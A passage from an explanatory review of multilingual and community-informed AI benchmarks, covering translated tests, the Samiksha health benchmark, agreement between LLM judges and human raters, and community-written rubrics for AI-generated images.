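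These gaps probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers sorted the tasks by the agent's success rate over only five simulated runs, so some tasks looked very hard or very easy by chance. Real users would have produced less extreme results on those tasks even if the simulation had been perfect. The simulated customer also had no nationality or dialect, so the study does not show how well a detailed persona would do.

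Personas, however, may not represent real people accurately. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared models playing survey respondents with 263 real respondents from a Lithuanian organisation, and found the models' answers plausible but not valid. Nobody has compared CCBench-Health's simulated conversations with those of real Afghan or Nepali users.

### CultureSynth and the limits of Wikipedia

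CultureSynth simulates an expert instead of a user. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba combined five library classification systems into 12 broad topics and 130 narrower ones. GPT-4, told to answer "from a local's perspective", then proposed more than 300 detailed topics and about 1,000 keywords for each language. For each keyword, the system retrieved Wikipedia pages in English and the target language, discarded those without relevant cultural content, and extracted facts. A language model turned each fact into a question and wrote an answer.

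Two native speakers of each language checked 120 question-answer pairs. On average, they judged 95.8% of the questions clear and 98.8% of the answers high-quality. They judged only 83.9% of the questions culturally relevant, meaning specific to a culture, and this share varied widely by language, with 95% for Spanish, 71% for Arabic and 67% for Korean.

The native speakers graded the answers against Wikipedia, where the facts had come from, so the 98.8% figure is good evidence that the model copied and expanded the facts faithfully. But a faithful answer would still have scored well if the Wikipedia page was wrong or one-sided.

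"Culturally relevant" also had a narrow meaning. A question qualified if its answer varied between cultures or if it mentioned something specific to a culture, such as a regional tradition. A question about an obscure medieval poet could qualify even if nobody would ask a chatbot about him. *CultureForest* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions from lists of norms, has a similar check. Annotators judge whether each answer option is consistent with a given norm, but not whether the situation in the question ever arises.

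Checking finished questions also cannot reveal what is missing. If GPT-4 did not generate a topic, or Wikipedia had no suitable page about it, the native speakers had no question on it to check. A model acting as a local is a poor substitute for a real local when the purpose is to find what Oh and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

Wikipedia makes this problem worse because an encyclopaedia mostly describes things and seldom records what people need help with. Chitale and colleagues searched Wikipedia for Indian cultural material and found pages on festivals, cuisine, traditional arts, architecture and religious practices. Such pages could supply many questions about how Hindus observe Shivratri, but would be less likely to prompt one about fasting with low blood pressure. Wikipedia also has poor coverage of everyday habits, the subject of BLEnD.

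Zhang and colleagues scored models by having a language model compare each one's answers with those of Google's Gemma 2, a baseline model of moderate ability. The "net win rate" is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. ChatGPT-4o came first of 14 models with a rate of 76%, although it was also the judge. A second judge, Qwen3, agreed with it in 85% of comparisons and ranked the same two models highest, so ChatGPT-4o's bias towards its own answers probably doesn't explain the ranking. Two judges can still miss the same things, and Chitale and colleagues found that an LLM judge agreed less with native speakers on nuances of language than on clear-cut matters such as toxicity. Zhang and colleagues also tested mostly models from 2024.

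### Machine-translated tests

Translation is the cheapest way to get a test in a new language, and it lets researchers compare models on the same tasks in every language, but it can change the task. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes tests whose makers translated questions and answer options separately. In languages with grammatical gender, this can give away the correct option, because only that option has the gender the question requires.

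*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 tests used to rank language models in Icelandic, which has few speakers and comparatively little digital text. Three of its authors labelled samples from each test as valid, flawed or severely flawed. Results for six of the tests are below. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a text, ARC contains American school science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense. Two Icelandic rankings, EuroEval and Miðeind, use different versions of ARC.

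| Test | How its makers produced it | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation, with most names changed to Icelandic ones | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
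| MultiWikiQA | Generated from Wikipedia | 250 | Under half valid |
| WinoGrande | Human translation and adaptation | 109 | None severely flawed |

One faulty item in the EuroEval version of ARC consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In the Miðeind version, an attempt to use Icelandic names changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his method of treating milk. MultiWikiQA paired an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of a "Sigurjón Nordal", whom the article never mentions.

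The study probably overstates how badly such errors damage the tests. Its "severely flawed" label covered wrong answers as well as items that were obviously or poorly machine-translated, some of which a model could still answer. The annotators knew how some of the tests had been made, and they often disagreed about HellaSwag, MMLU and the EuroEval version of ARC, though for HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), an automated audit of five tests in 20 European languages, also found that HellaSwag had the worst translations.

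Human involvement did not guarantee quality either. The Belebele paper reports that fluent experts translated the reading test without machine translation. In one Icelandic item, the answer should have been the country Turkey, but the translation gives the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation anyway. Careful correction can make generated questions much better. IcelandicQA, which a model generated from Wikipedia and people then corrected, had far fewer problems than the uncorrected MultiWikiQA.

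Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the errors affected the rankings of models, but Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did for machine-translated tests in European languages, in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. They compared eight models' answers to the same questions in English and in translation. The chance of a correct answer was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower when there was a translation error. By one count, 63% of the translated observations involved an error, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points.

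Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the models would rank without translation errors and found that the order barely changed. However, the regression described in the paper estimates a single effect of translation errors for all models, which makes large changes in rank unlikely from the start. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that errors harm every model equally. The languages were also all European, and translations into languages with less digital text may be worse.

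Native speakers are still needed to check translations by more recent models. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes translating English tests into Indian languages. Leading models translated each item, a model scored the translation out of 100, and anything below 98 was corrected and checked again. Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the items that had passed and judged only 73.1% of them valid. The figure was 95.9% for Nepali but 49.2% for Urdu and 46.6% for Tamil. The released tests include the reviewers' corrections, but no human reviewed the other four-fifths of the items that passed.

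Local material needs checking too. The same project audited MILU, a collection of questions from Indian examinations, and removed more than 3,500 faulty items, most of them incomplete questions.

### Accuracy and relevance

All these checks compare an item with a list of norms, a Wikipedia page, or an English original. They can show that the item is faithful to that source, and often that it is clear and grammatical, but not that anyone needs the answer. For example, one ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain. A flawless Icelandic translation would fairly test whether a model can do the same science task in Icelandic, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the model can help an Icelandic user. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* likewise distinguishes comparing languages from reflecting the situations their speakers encounter.

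One rough test of a benchmark's relevance is whether users prefer the models that score well on it. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark scores with votes on Chatbot Arena. For Chinese, the correlation was .68 for CMMLU, a test developed in Chinese, and .47 and .49 for two translated versions of MMLU. This suggests that local tests are closer to what users value.

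But local material does not always have this advantage. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a slight to moderate negative correlation between users' votes and scores on INCLUDE, which draws on local examinations. This is probably because examination questions mostly reward recall and reasoning, whoever wrote them. Votes also measure need imperfectly, since they do not show whether the preferred answer solved a problem.

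Zhang and colleagues could have run a more direct check with little extra work. They already had 14 native speakers reading 840 questions and answers, and could have asked them whether they or anyone they knew would ever put each question to a chatbot. Their responses would have shown how many of the questions they thought people would ask, though not which topics were missing.

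## How is a benchmark built with a community?

Samiksha, the benchmark behind the Shivratri question, began with interviews about what people ask. Hamna and colleagues built it between June and August 2025 and presented it at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers. They worked at Karya, an Indian company that pays people in poorer communities to produce data for AI; the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to give the public more influence over AI; and Microsoft Research India.

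### From interviews to questions

The team interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They had planned to collect sample questions with model answers, but soon switched to looser conversations. They asked what people in each community wanted to know, whom they usually turned to, and whether advice from the internet had ever caused harm. One organisation said that some people want information about sexual health without stigma, and that others put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Another had built a chatbot that never caught on because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web, a problem that a benchmark score would not have revealed.

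The researchers grouped their notes into 15 topics and then into eight themes: access to care, injuries and infections, chronic illness, wellness, reproductive health, pregnancy and birth, children's health, and care of older people. They added a ninth category for everything else. For each theme they wrote a definition and sample questions in Indian English, which became part of the writers' instructions.

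Karya recruited 15 native speakers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 questions across the themes and could skip any theme. Most were used to transcription or translation and found such an open-ended task hard at first, so coordinators helped them individually and asked for revisions. Together they wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language.

The health organisations therefore influenced the choice of topics, although the researchers drew up the final list. The writers had less influence because only the ninth category, about 90 of the 810 questions, let them raise subjects nobody had anticipated.

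### What the local writers contributed

In one Hindi question, the older women in a family say a baby should breastfeed straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and the writer asks what the family should do. The women's advice matches that of the World Health Organization, which recommends starting within an hour of birth. An outsider inventing a question about Indian grandmothers and childbirth might well have had them defend a superstition instead. A good answer would help the family ask the doctors for their reasons, without assuming that the hospital must be right.

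Someone writing in Kannada wanted to know how to complain about the primary health centre (a government clinic) near their home, which asks patients for money. A person who had never used one of these clinics might not think of this problem. The question would also be out of place in a medical examination, because the answer is a complaints procedure.

A Malayalam writer asked whether it was true, as a friend had said, that women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children. An outsider might easily think to test a chatbot on fertility myths but would be unlikely to know this one.

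Hamna and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, and some of the others are less distinctive. One writer asked whether they would get diabetes because both their parents had it, which people ask in many countries.

### Scoring without reference answers

The team had three models answer all 810 questions: Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI; Qwen3, from Alibaba; and Llama 3.1, from Meta. There were no reference answers to compare the responses with. Writing them would have taken doctors' time, and good advice varies. Hamna and colleagues also worried that a single official answer would bring back the institutional bias they were trying to avoid. For instance, a hospital's reference answer to the breastfeeding question might simply tell the family to follow the doctors' instructions.

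Twenty-three native speakers, twelve of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining each rating. They then chose the answer they preferred from each of a series of pairs. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also rated and compared the answers. Sarvam-M was one of the models under test, so the team could check whether it favoured its own answers.

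The LLM judges gave most answers close to full marks. People gave lower scores, which varied about four times as much relative to the average. All the judges, human and LLM, ranked Llama last, but the order of the top two models depended on the judge. In the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o gave Sarvam-M the highest win rate. Sarvam-M, when used as a judge, gave the highest win rate to Qwen3 rather than to itself.

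The team also measured correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Each LLM judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores, compared with 0.40 between the two LLM judges. The correlation with people's scores was lowest for helpfulness (0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M) and highest for accuracy (0.16 and 0.11). Hamna and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges apply similar standards of quality, which differ from people's, and cannot replace human raters in this setting.

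Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. When rating single answers, people had guidelines with examples of what each rating meant, while the LLM judges' prompt only described the criteria. When comparing pairs, people followed their personal preference, while the LLM judges had instructions to weigh accuracy, completeness and safety. The study therefore doesn't show how closely the LLM judges would have matched people given the same instructions.

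### Whether noise explains the low correlation

An LLM judge can also have a low correlation with people because the people disagree with each other. Neither the main text of the CHI paper nor its appendices report how well the 23 raters agreed. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, explain that the released ratings do not identify individual raters, who seldom scored the same answers. Nobody can therefore calculate their agreement from the released data. (The follow-up also counts 15 raters, where the CHI paper has 23.)

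The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects consistent differences between the answers, as opposed to chance or one rater's quirks. Low reliability limits how high a correlation can be, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains in a study of a different kind of rating. When both sets of scores are noisy, the limit is:

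highest expected correlation = √(reliability of human scores × reliability of judge's scores)

Suppose the human scores have a reliability of 0.25 and the LLM judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8. Even if both sets of scores measured exactly the same quality, we should not expect their correlation to exceed √(0.25 × 0.8), or about 0.45.

Such low reliability is plausible for human ratings. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) examined 80 trained raters who scored language learners' speech. One rater's fluency scores had a reliability of only 0.37, while the average of all 80 had a reliability of about 0.98. With these values, the formula limits the correlation between one rater and the average to 0.60, which is close to what the study found.

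Dividing an observed correlation by its limit estimates what the correlation would be without noise. With the assumed reliabilities, the correlation between LLM judges and people rises from 0.13 to about 0.29. The correlation between two LLM judges, which has a limit of 0.8, rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap between the two figures, but probably not all of it. Noise alone could reduce perfect agreement to 0.13 only if the human scores had a reliability of about 0.02, which would make them almost useless.

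Hamna and colleagues argue that their narrow confidence intervals show genuine disagreement. The interval for the correlation between GPT-4o's and people's accuracy ratings, for example, runs from 0.09 to 0.22. But these intervals show how much the correlation might change with a different sample of questions. Noisy ratings would lower the correlation in every sample, so the interval could be narrow and still reflect noise.

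Pariksha, a related dataset from 2024, is a better test because three people rated each answer. Mukherjee and colleagues compared those ratings with scores from five LLM judges on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlations.

| Criterion | Two people | An LLM judge and a person | Two LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | .47 | .42 | .53 |
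| Natural, grammatical language | .36 | .21 | .36 |
| Unsupported claims | .36 | .24 | .35 |

An LLM judge's scores vary less by chance than a person's, so if the judge measured the same thing as people, it should correlate with a person at least as well as two people correlate with each other. On task quality, which covers requirements a rater can check, the LLM judges came close to this human level. On the other two criteria they reached only 58% and 66% of it, and noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the gap.

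This supports Hamna and colleagues' conclusion, although it comes from a different dataset and only one of the criteria was easy to check. The results also varied by language. In Bengali, LLM judges agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, but in Telugu there was hardly any difference.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had 14 models rescore part of Samiksha. The models' correlation, averaged over the four criteria, was 0.09 with people and 0.18 with each other. The original figure of 0.40 between LLM judges may therefore be partly due to the choice of GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, though it was calculated from scores averaged over the criteria, which are less noisy. GPT-5.5, a newer model, had an overall correlation of only 0.12 with people. The best result was 0.18, from a version of Sarvam-M that received a few human-rated examples with each question.

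Using a panel of LLM judges would help only up to a point, because averaging their scores removes the quirks of individual judges but keeps any tendency they share. For the last two criteria in the table, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited panel of the judges they tested would match people less well than one more human rater would.

### When people prefer a wrong answer

Raters could be perfectly consistent and still prefer bad medical advice. Samiksha's raters were not medical experts, and they judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy and correct "based on general knowledge". They told the team that accuracy was hard to judge and that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and length.

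Hamna and colleagues report that people penalised even subtle factual errors that the LLM judges tended to overlook. But the study has no medical reference to confirm that these were errors, so the LLM judges may sometimes have been right.

Samiksha's ratings are good evidence of whether local people find an answer clear and relevant, but weak evidence of whether it is medically sound. For the writer who wanted to control diabetes without medication, a diet and exercise plan might seem more helpful than advice to keep taking their tablets and see a doctor, but following that plan would be dangerous for some patients. Hamna and colleagues accept that experts should judge accuracy and safety with a separate rubric.

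The health organisations had asked for a chatbot that begins by asking for missing details, because users' first messages are often incomplete. Samiksha allows only one reply per question, so it cannot test whether a model makes good use of those details. A model that replied with a question might even have lost marks for completeness.

### Real questions that went unscored

Samiksha adapted real user questions but left them out of the scoring by both people and LLM judges. Two of the organisations had shared messages sent to their chatbots, and Karya's workers adapted 260 logged questions from English into each of the three languages. These were often short and dependent on context, such as "Tell me about implants." Some came from the middle of a conversation, and others mentioned medicines or government schemes that did not carry over well to another language or region. The workers did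 not have the medical knowledge to accurately translate a question about how to take "the shadow pill".

The 810 scored questions probably differ from real use in several ways:

- The instructions asked writers to include relevant context, which real users often leave out.
- Writers imagined asking a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Someone might ask a chatbot a more embarrassing question.
- The sample questions influenced them. Besides the rat bites, Hamna and colleagues suspect that a sample about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy led one writer to ask whether papaya leaves help with dengue.
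- Invented questions tended to be less urgent than those people face in practice.
- Each theme had the same number of questions, however often people ask about it.

Hamna and colleagues concede that the samples influenced the writers and that the questions lacked urgency, and they suggest adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums. Until those are added, the scored part of Samiksha reflects what the writers imagined people would ask. The writers were regular chatbot users with local knowledge, so their guesses are probably better than a distant researcher's.

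### The expanded Samiksha

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a much larger version with 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance. It covers ten Indian languages and Indian English, and draws on interviews with 14 organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* presents the process as repeatable, and Chitale and colleagues repeated it to collect 4,399 questions on the same four subjects.

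The new version tries to correct some faults of the first. Writers were told to ask things they were genuinely curious about, and language experts rejected questions that copied the samples or sounded like exam questions. But people still wrote the questions on request, so Karya overstates the case when it calls them "real-world queries".

Because the first raters had struggled to judge accuracy, the new ones said whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it only after checking, or want an expert to check it. This question is fairer to people without medical training, but it measures medical correctness less directly. Raters also judged how well each answer understood their local context. One option was "this question would not be asked in my local context", which is close to the relevance check that CultureSynth lacked.

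Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh, and models sometimes answered Indian users as if they were Bangladeshi, a problem that a trivia test would probably miss. One model recommended Bangladeshi payment services in reply to a question about paying an electricity bill online, and another cited Bangladeshi labour law in reply to a question about paid leave for training. The models had no information about the user's location, so the mistake was understandable, but they could have replied with a question about it. Naming the country in the question would have hidden the problem, as in Branco and colleagues' Portuguese test.

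The results for GPT-5 show how much depends on the method of scoring:

| Who judged, and how | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|
| LLM judges, single answers | 1st of 17 |
| LLM judges, pairs of answers | 1st of 14 |
| People, single answers | 14th of 14 |
| People, pairs of answers | 2nd of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and interpret it as a fundamental disagreement between people and LLM judges, but that interpretation relies on people's ratings of single answers. When people compared pairs of answers, they largely agreed with the LLM judges about GPT-5, and even ranked it first in Kannada and Telugu. GPT-5 ranked low when people rated single answers, but it scored only 0.25 points below the best model on a scale from 1 to 3.

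The scoring rules may explain part of the discrepancy. For content and language, people rating a single answer ticked any faults they noticed. One fault lowered the score from 3 to 2, and two or more lowered it to 1. Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as wordy and full of jargon, so raters may have ticked many faults in them. A person could notice those faults and still prefer GPT-5's answer to a rival's. Measured preferences therefore depend on how researchers ask, even without an LLM judge.

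Many answers in the new version had two human raters, which could have filled the main gap in the first study. But Bhat and colleagues give no figure for the raters' agreement on individual answers. They report only that both sets of ratings produced the same top three models, with moderate disagreement in the middle of the rankings.

### Newer LLM judges in Indian languages

Several studies from 2026 found much closer agreement between LLM judges and people, mostly on narrower tasks. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions in Telugu, a Gemini model's scores correlated with people's at 0.86. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort parts of medical conversations into categories. Its agreement with the averaged human labels was 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, higher than the 0.68 and 0.72 between two people. The comparison favours GPT-5.1 somewhat,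 because the average of two people's labels is less noisy than one person's labels.

Results for safety labels were more mixed. Researchers often measure agreement on labels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and people who labelled answers in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 labelled whether a model had refused a request. Its agreement with native speakers was almost perfect in four of the five Indian languages tested, but the Telugu reviewer rejected 68 of 320 labels. The native speakers saw Gemma's label before marking it right or wrong, which probably made them more likely to agree.

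Agreement is lower when the task is to judge overall quality. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews the original Pariksha results. The average kappa between people and the LLM judge was 0.49 for pairs of answers and 0.31 for single answers. People and the LLM judge still ranked the models similarly in the paired comparisons, because many individual disagreements cancel out in an average.

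*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested how well newer LLM judges could predict preferences between answers. It scored them by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each possible verdict equally and has a maximum of 100. The best judge scored 65.5 in Hindi and 54.8 in Urdu. The best score in French was only 41.6, so the difficulty is not confined to languages with little digital text.

These results fit the pattern in Pariksha, where LLM judges agree most with people when there is a fact or a clear category to check. Samiksha's questions about family conflicts, costs and mistrust of doctors seldom have one. Models newer than GPT-5.5 might judge the answers better, but the existing ratings are not enough to tell whether a model has reached human level. That would require several identifiable people to rate the same answers, and doctors to check the medical advice separately.

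## Can communities decide what counts as a good answer?

Hamna and colleagues drew Samiksha's scoring criteria from the health organisations' guidance rather than letting the raters choose them. Because criteria determine which answers score best, a community could write every question in a benchmark and still see models rewarded for qualities its members don't care about.

Several of the most detailed studies of community criteria are about AI-generated images, which rarely have one correct version. These studies apply only partly to chatbot answers, where facts often matter more. An earlier project dealt with chatbots directly.

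### Rules for chatbots from group discussions

Google DeepMind developed STELA, a process for finding out how people want chatbots to behave. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online discussions between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latin Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

The groups discussed sample conversations instead of abstract principles. In one, a chatbot tells someone from rural Southeast Asia that five years as a software engineer disqualifies them from a scholarship. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell whether they qualified and sent them to someone who could. The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

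Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with those that developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories and counted some rules in more than one. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the community entries, but 30% of Claude's, 38% of Sparrow's and 73% of Llama 2's. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the community entries, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's.

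The choice of conversations may explain some of this difference. The researchers left out the most toxic samples to protect participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against obvious abuse. Many samples also involved subtle bias against the participants' own groups, which would prompt requests for impartiality. This selection weakens the evidence that these communities worry less about harm than developers do. The comparison more strongly supports the conclusion that discussion produces specific, usable rules.

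STELA's participants did not have to reach agreement, and the researchers wrote the final rules. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, and that nobody yet knew whether its rules would reduce harm better than developers' rules.

### What accuracy scores leave out

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "thin" descriptions of an action, such as one eye closing, from "thick" descriptions that include its meaning, such as a wink to share a joke or signal a conspiracy. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI-generated images. A thin evaluation checks whether the objects in an image look right, while a thick one considers what the image means to the people it depicts.

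The Google Research team worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local partners helped recruit people from different religions, regions and backgrounds. Each participant wrote prompts about their own culture, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They first commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation, and instead identified five criteria from the participants' comments.

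| Criterion | What people judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular thing looks as it does in reality | Sri Lankans could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower, their tallest building |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to this culture and not a similar one | Long dresses and hijabs looked more Arab than Pakistani |
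| Coherence | Whether the details fit together and fit local customs | Women wore jewellery at a press club, where a participant said women go to protest |
| Connotation | What the image implies about people | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which recalled a Western stereotype |

Only incorrectness resembles an ordinary accuracy score, and it works only for some subjects. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this limit from focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants judged accuracy when a subject had a recognised appearance, as the Badshahi Mosque does, but they did not expect a single correct image of a South Asian family.

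*CulturalFrames* (2025) offers some independent support for the coherence criterion. When its raters gave an image a low quality score, they marked it as unnatural about half the time, usually because the scene or its cultural details seemed implausible for the setting. Chatbot answers can have the same fault. A reply to the Shivratri question could be right about blood pressure but recommend a boiled egg for strength, which many people keeping the fast would refuse.

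The researchers wrote the five criteria to summarize what people said, and they did not design the study to test whether others would apply the criteria consistently. Some reactions were also hard to explain. Participants in India and Sri Lanka said "there's a vibe" about images they disliked, which is a real response, but a judge could not score it from a written rubric.

### From conversation to rubric

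*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, tries to turn such conversations into something a machine can apply. The team worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Members of the research team belonged to each community and picked two objects for it:

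- **UK:** a guide cane, and a braille notetaker, which is an electronic device for reading and writing braille;
- **Tamil Nadu:** the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum;
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at 10 or 16 images of each object, or heard descriptions of the images. They said whether each image could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed what mattered most in a good depiction. The researchers separated the visible features people mentioned from their reasons for mentioning them. They dropped features people disagreed about or considered less essential, and turned the rest into yes/no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

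Participants in all three communities cared whether the object would work and whether someone could mistake it for something else. Blind participants, for example, objected to guide canes that looked like the walking sticks sighted people use.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. The table compares the two rubrics for the braille notetaker.

| Feature | Community rubric | GPT-4o's rubric |
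|---|---|---|
| Shape | A thin rectangular box | Like an electronic notepad, and portable |
| Braille | Raised dots, never on a screen, in cells two dots wide and three or four high | Rows of raised dots |
| Keyboard | QWERTY or braille; a braille keyboard has three or four keys on each side of a space bar, all in a straight line | QWERTY or braille keys |
| Screen | Must not look like a laptop or calculator with a screen | Must have a screen or other display for visual feedback |
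| Other objects | No pen and paper, and no manual typewriter | Not mentioned |

GPT-4o's worst mistake was requiring a braille notetaker to have a visual display, since many have no screen and a blind user could not read one. Its criterion for the braille itself was too vague, because rows of raised dots can be meaningless. GPT-4o also required a red band on the guide cane, although participants explained that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was much better, and differed from the community's mainly by allowing silk as well as cotton.

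The comparison gives the communities some advantage. Participants had seen faulty images before they listed their criteria, which probably explains why their rubric rules out typewriters. GPT-4o saw no images and had one attempt. Newer models might also write better rubrics. Still, the result shows that a model's rubric can contain a serious error that community members would notice immediately.

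Johnson and colleagues argue that community participation would matter even if models had all the facts, because facts alone don't determine what a community wants. Their blind participants knew that not all notetakers have braille keyboards, but preferred images that show them because they emphasise touch and support the participants' campaign for investment in accessible technology. However, the final rubric accepts either kind of keyboard, so a model gets no credit for following this preference.

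### How well GPT-4o applied the rubrics

Johnson and colleagues generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who had led the relevant workshops and GPT-4o each scored the images with the community rubric. They agreed on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the images were bad. A judge that failed every image without looking would often have agreed with the researcher more than GPT-4o did, as the last column shows.

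| Object | Images the researcher passed | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge failed every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this crude rule only on the guide cane. It was good at obvious features, such as whether the cane had white sections (98% agreement), but poor at several features that the communities considered essential. The researcher found valid braille cells in 10% of the notetaker images, while GPT-4o found them in 66%. A community can therefore choose a good criterion that a model then misapplies. Newer models may be better at reading such details.

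People can misread a rubric too. A second researcher, who had not run the workshops, scored the same images and agreed with the first on at least 88% of them for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane. They also disagreed about individual criteria, such as one that ruled out "heavy embellishments" on the saree. The workshop leader knew that participants accepted a decorated border, but the second researcher took the criterion to forbid any decoration. The written rubric left out part of what the community meant, and example images might convey some of it.

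Rubrics show what a model gets wrong. For instance, whenever the image model GPT Image-1 failed to depict a notetaker correctly, the braille was invalid, which gives a developer something specific to fix.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that their method is not feasible for the thousands of communities that makers of general-purpose models would need to consult, so they suggest that community members first check a model's draft rubric. Asking people to comment in their own time, or to correct a draft, would take less work. But live conversation helped reveal why people cared about a feature, and it is unclear how much of that a quicker method would preserve.

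### Why locals and outsiders rate differently

Companies often hire raters from outside the culture they are judging. To study how much this matters, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 judgements from raters in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The raters judged images of ordinary things, such as cars, cooking pots and plates of food. One rater from each region looked at each image and, in one task, marked the parts of the world where the object or background could be found.

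Locals were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs as typical of their region. Results for AI-generated images were mixed overall. Among the images that divided the raters, outsiders tended to accept stereotypes that locals rejected, such as rural scenes with basic infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, or meat and potatoes for Europe. Locals more often accepted ordinary images with few regional features, such as a plain bag.

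The evidence for this pattern comes from selected examples and 23 survey responses, so it does not show how often outsiders make the mistake. The regions are also very broad, since a rater anywhere in Africa counted as a local for the whole continent. But the explanation is plausible. Someone who has never visited a place may recognise it only by its most distinctive features, and a benchmark scored by such people would reward exaggeration. An automatic measure of how well an image matched a region's name also gave higher scores to stereotyped images of Africa and Southeast Asia than to real photographs.

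Hall and colleagues recommend using both local and outside raters, because an image that outsiders find typical and locals don't may well be a stereotype. Outsiders' ratings are useful for this comparison, even if they are poor evidence of what a place is like.

Locals may also be unaware of customs elsewhere in their own country. At the Pakistani workshop run by Qadri and colleagues, one participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in the northern town of Skardu, including contests with eggs. Another had never heard of Nauroz being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi. A Pakistani rater from Karachi might therefore reject an accurate image of Nauroz in Skardu.

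### When members disagree or prefer to be flattered

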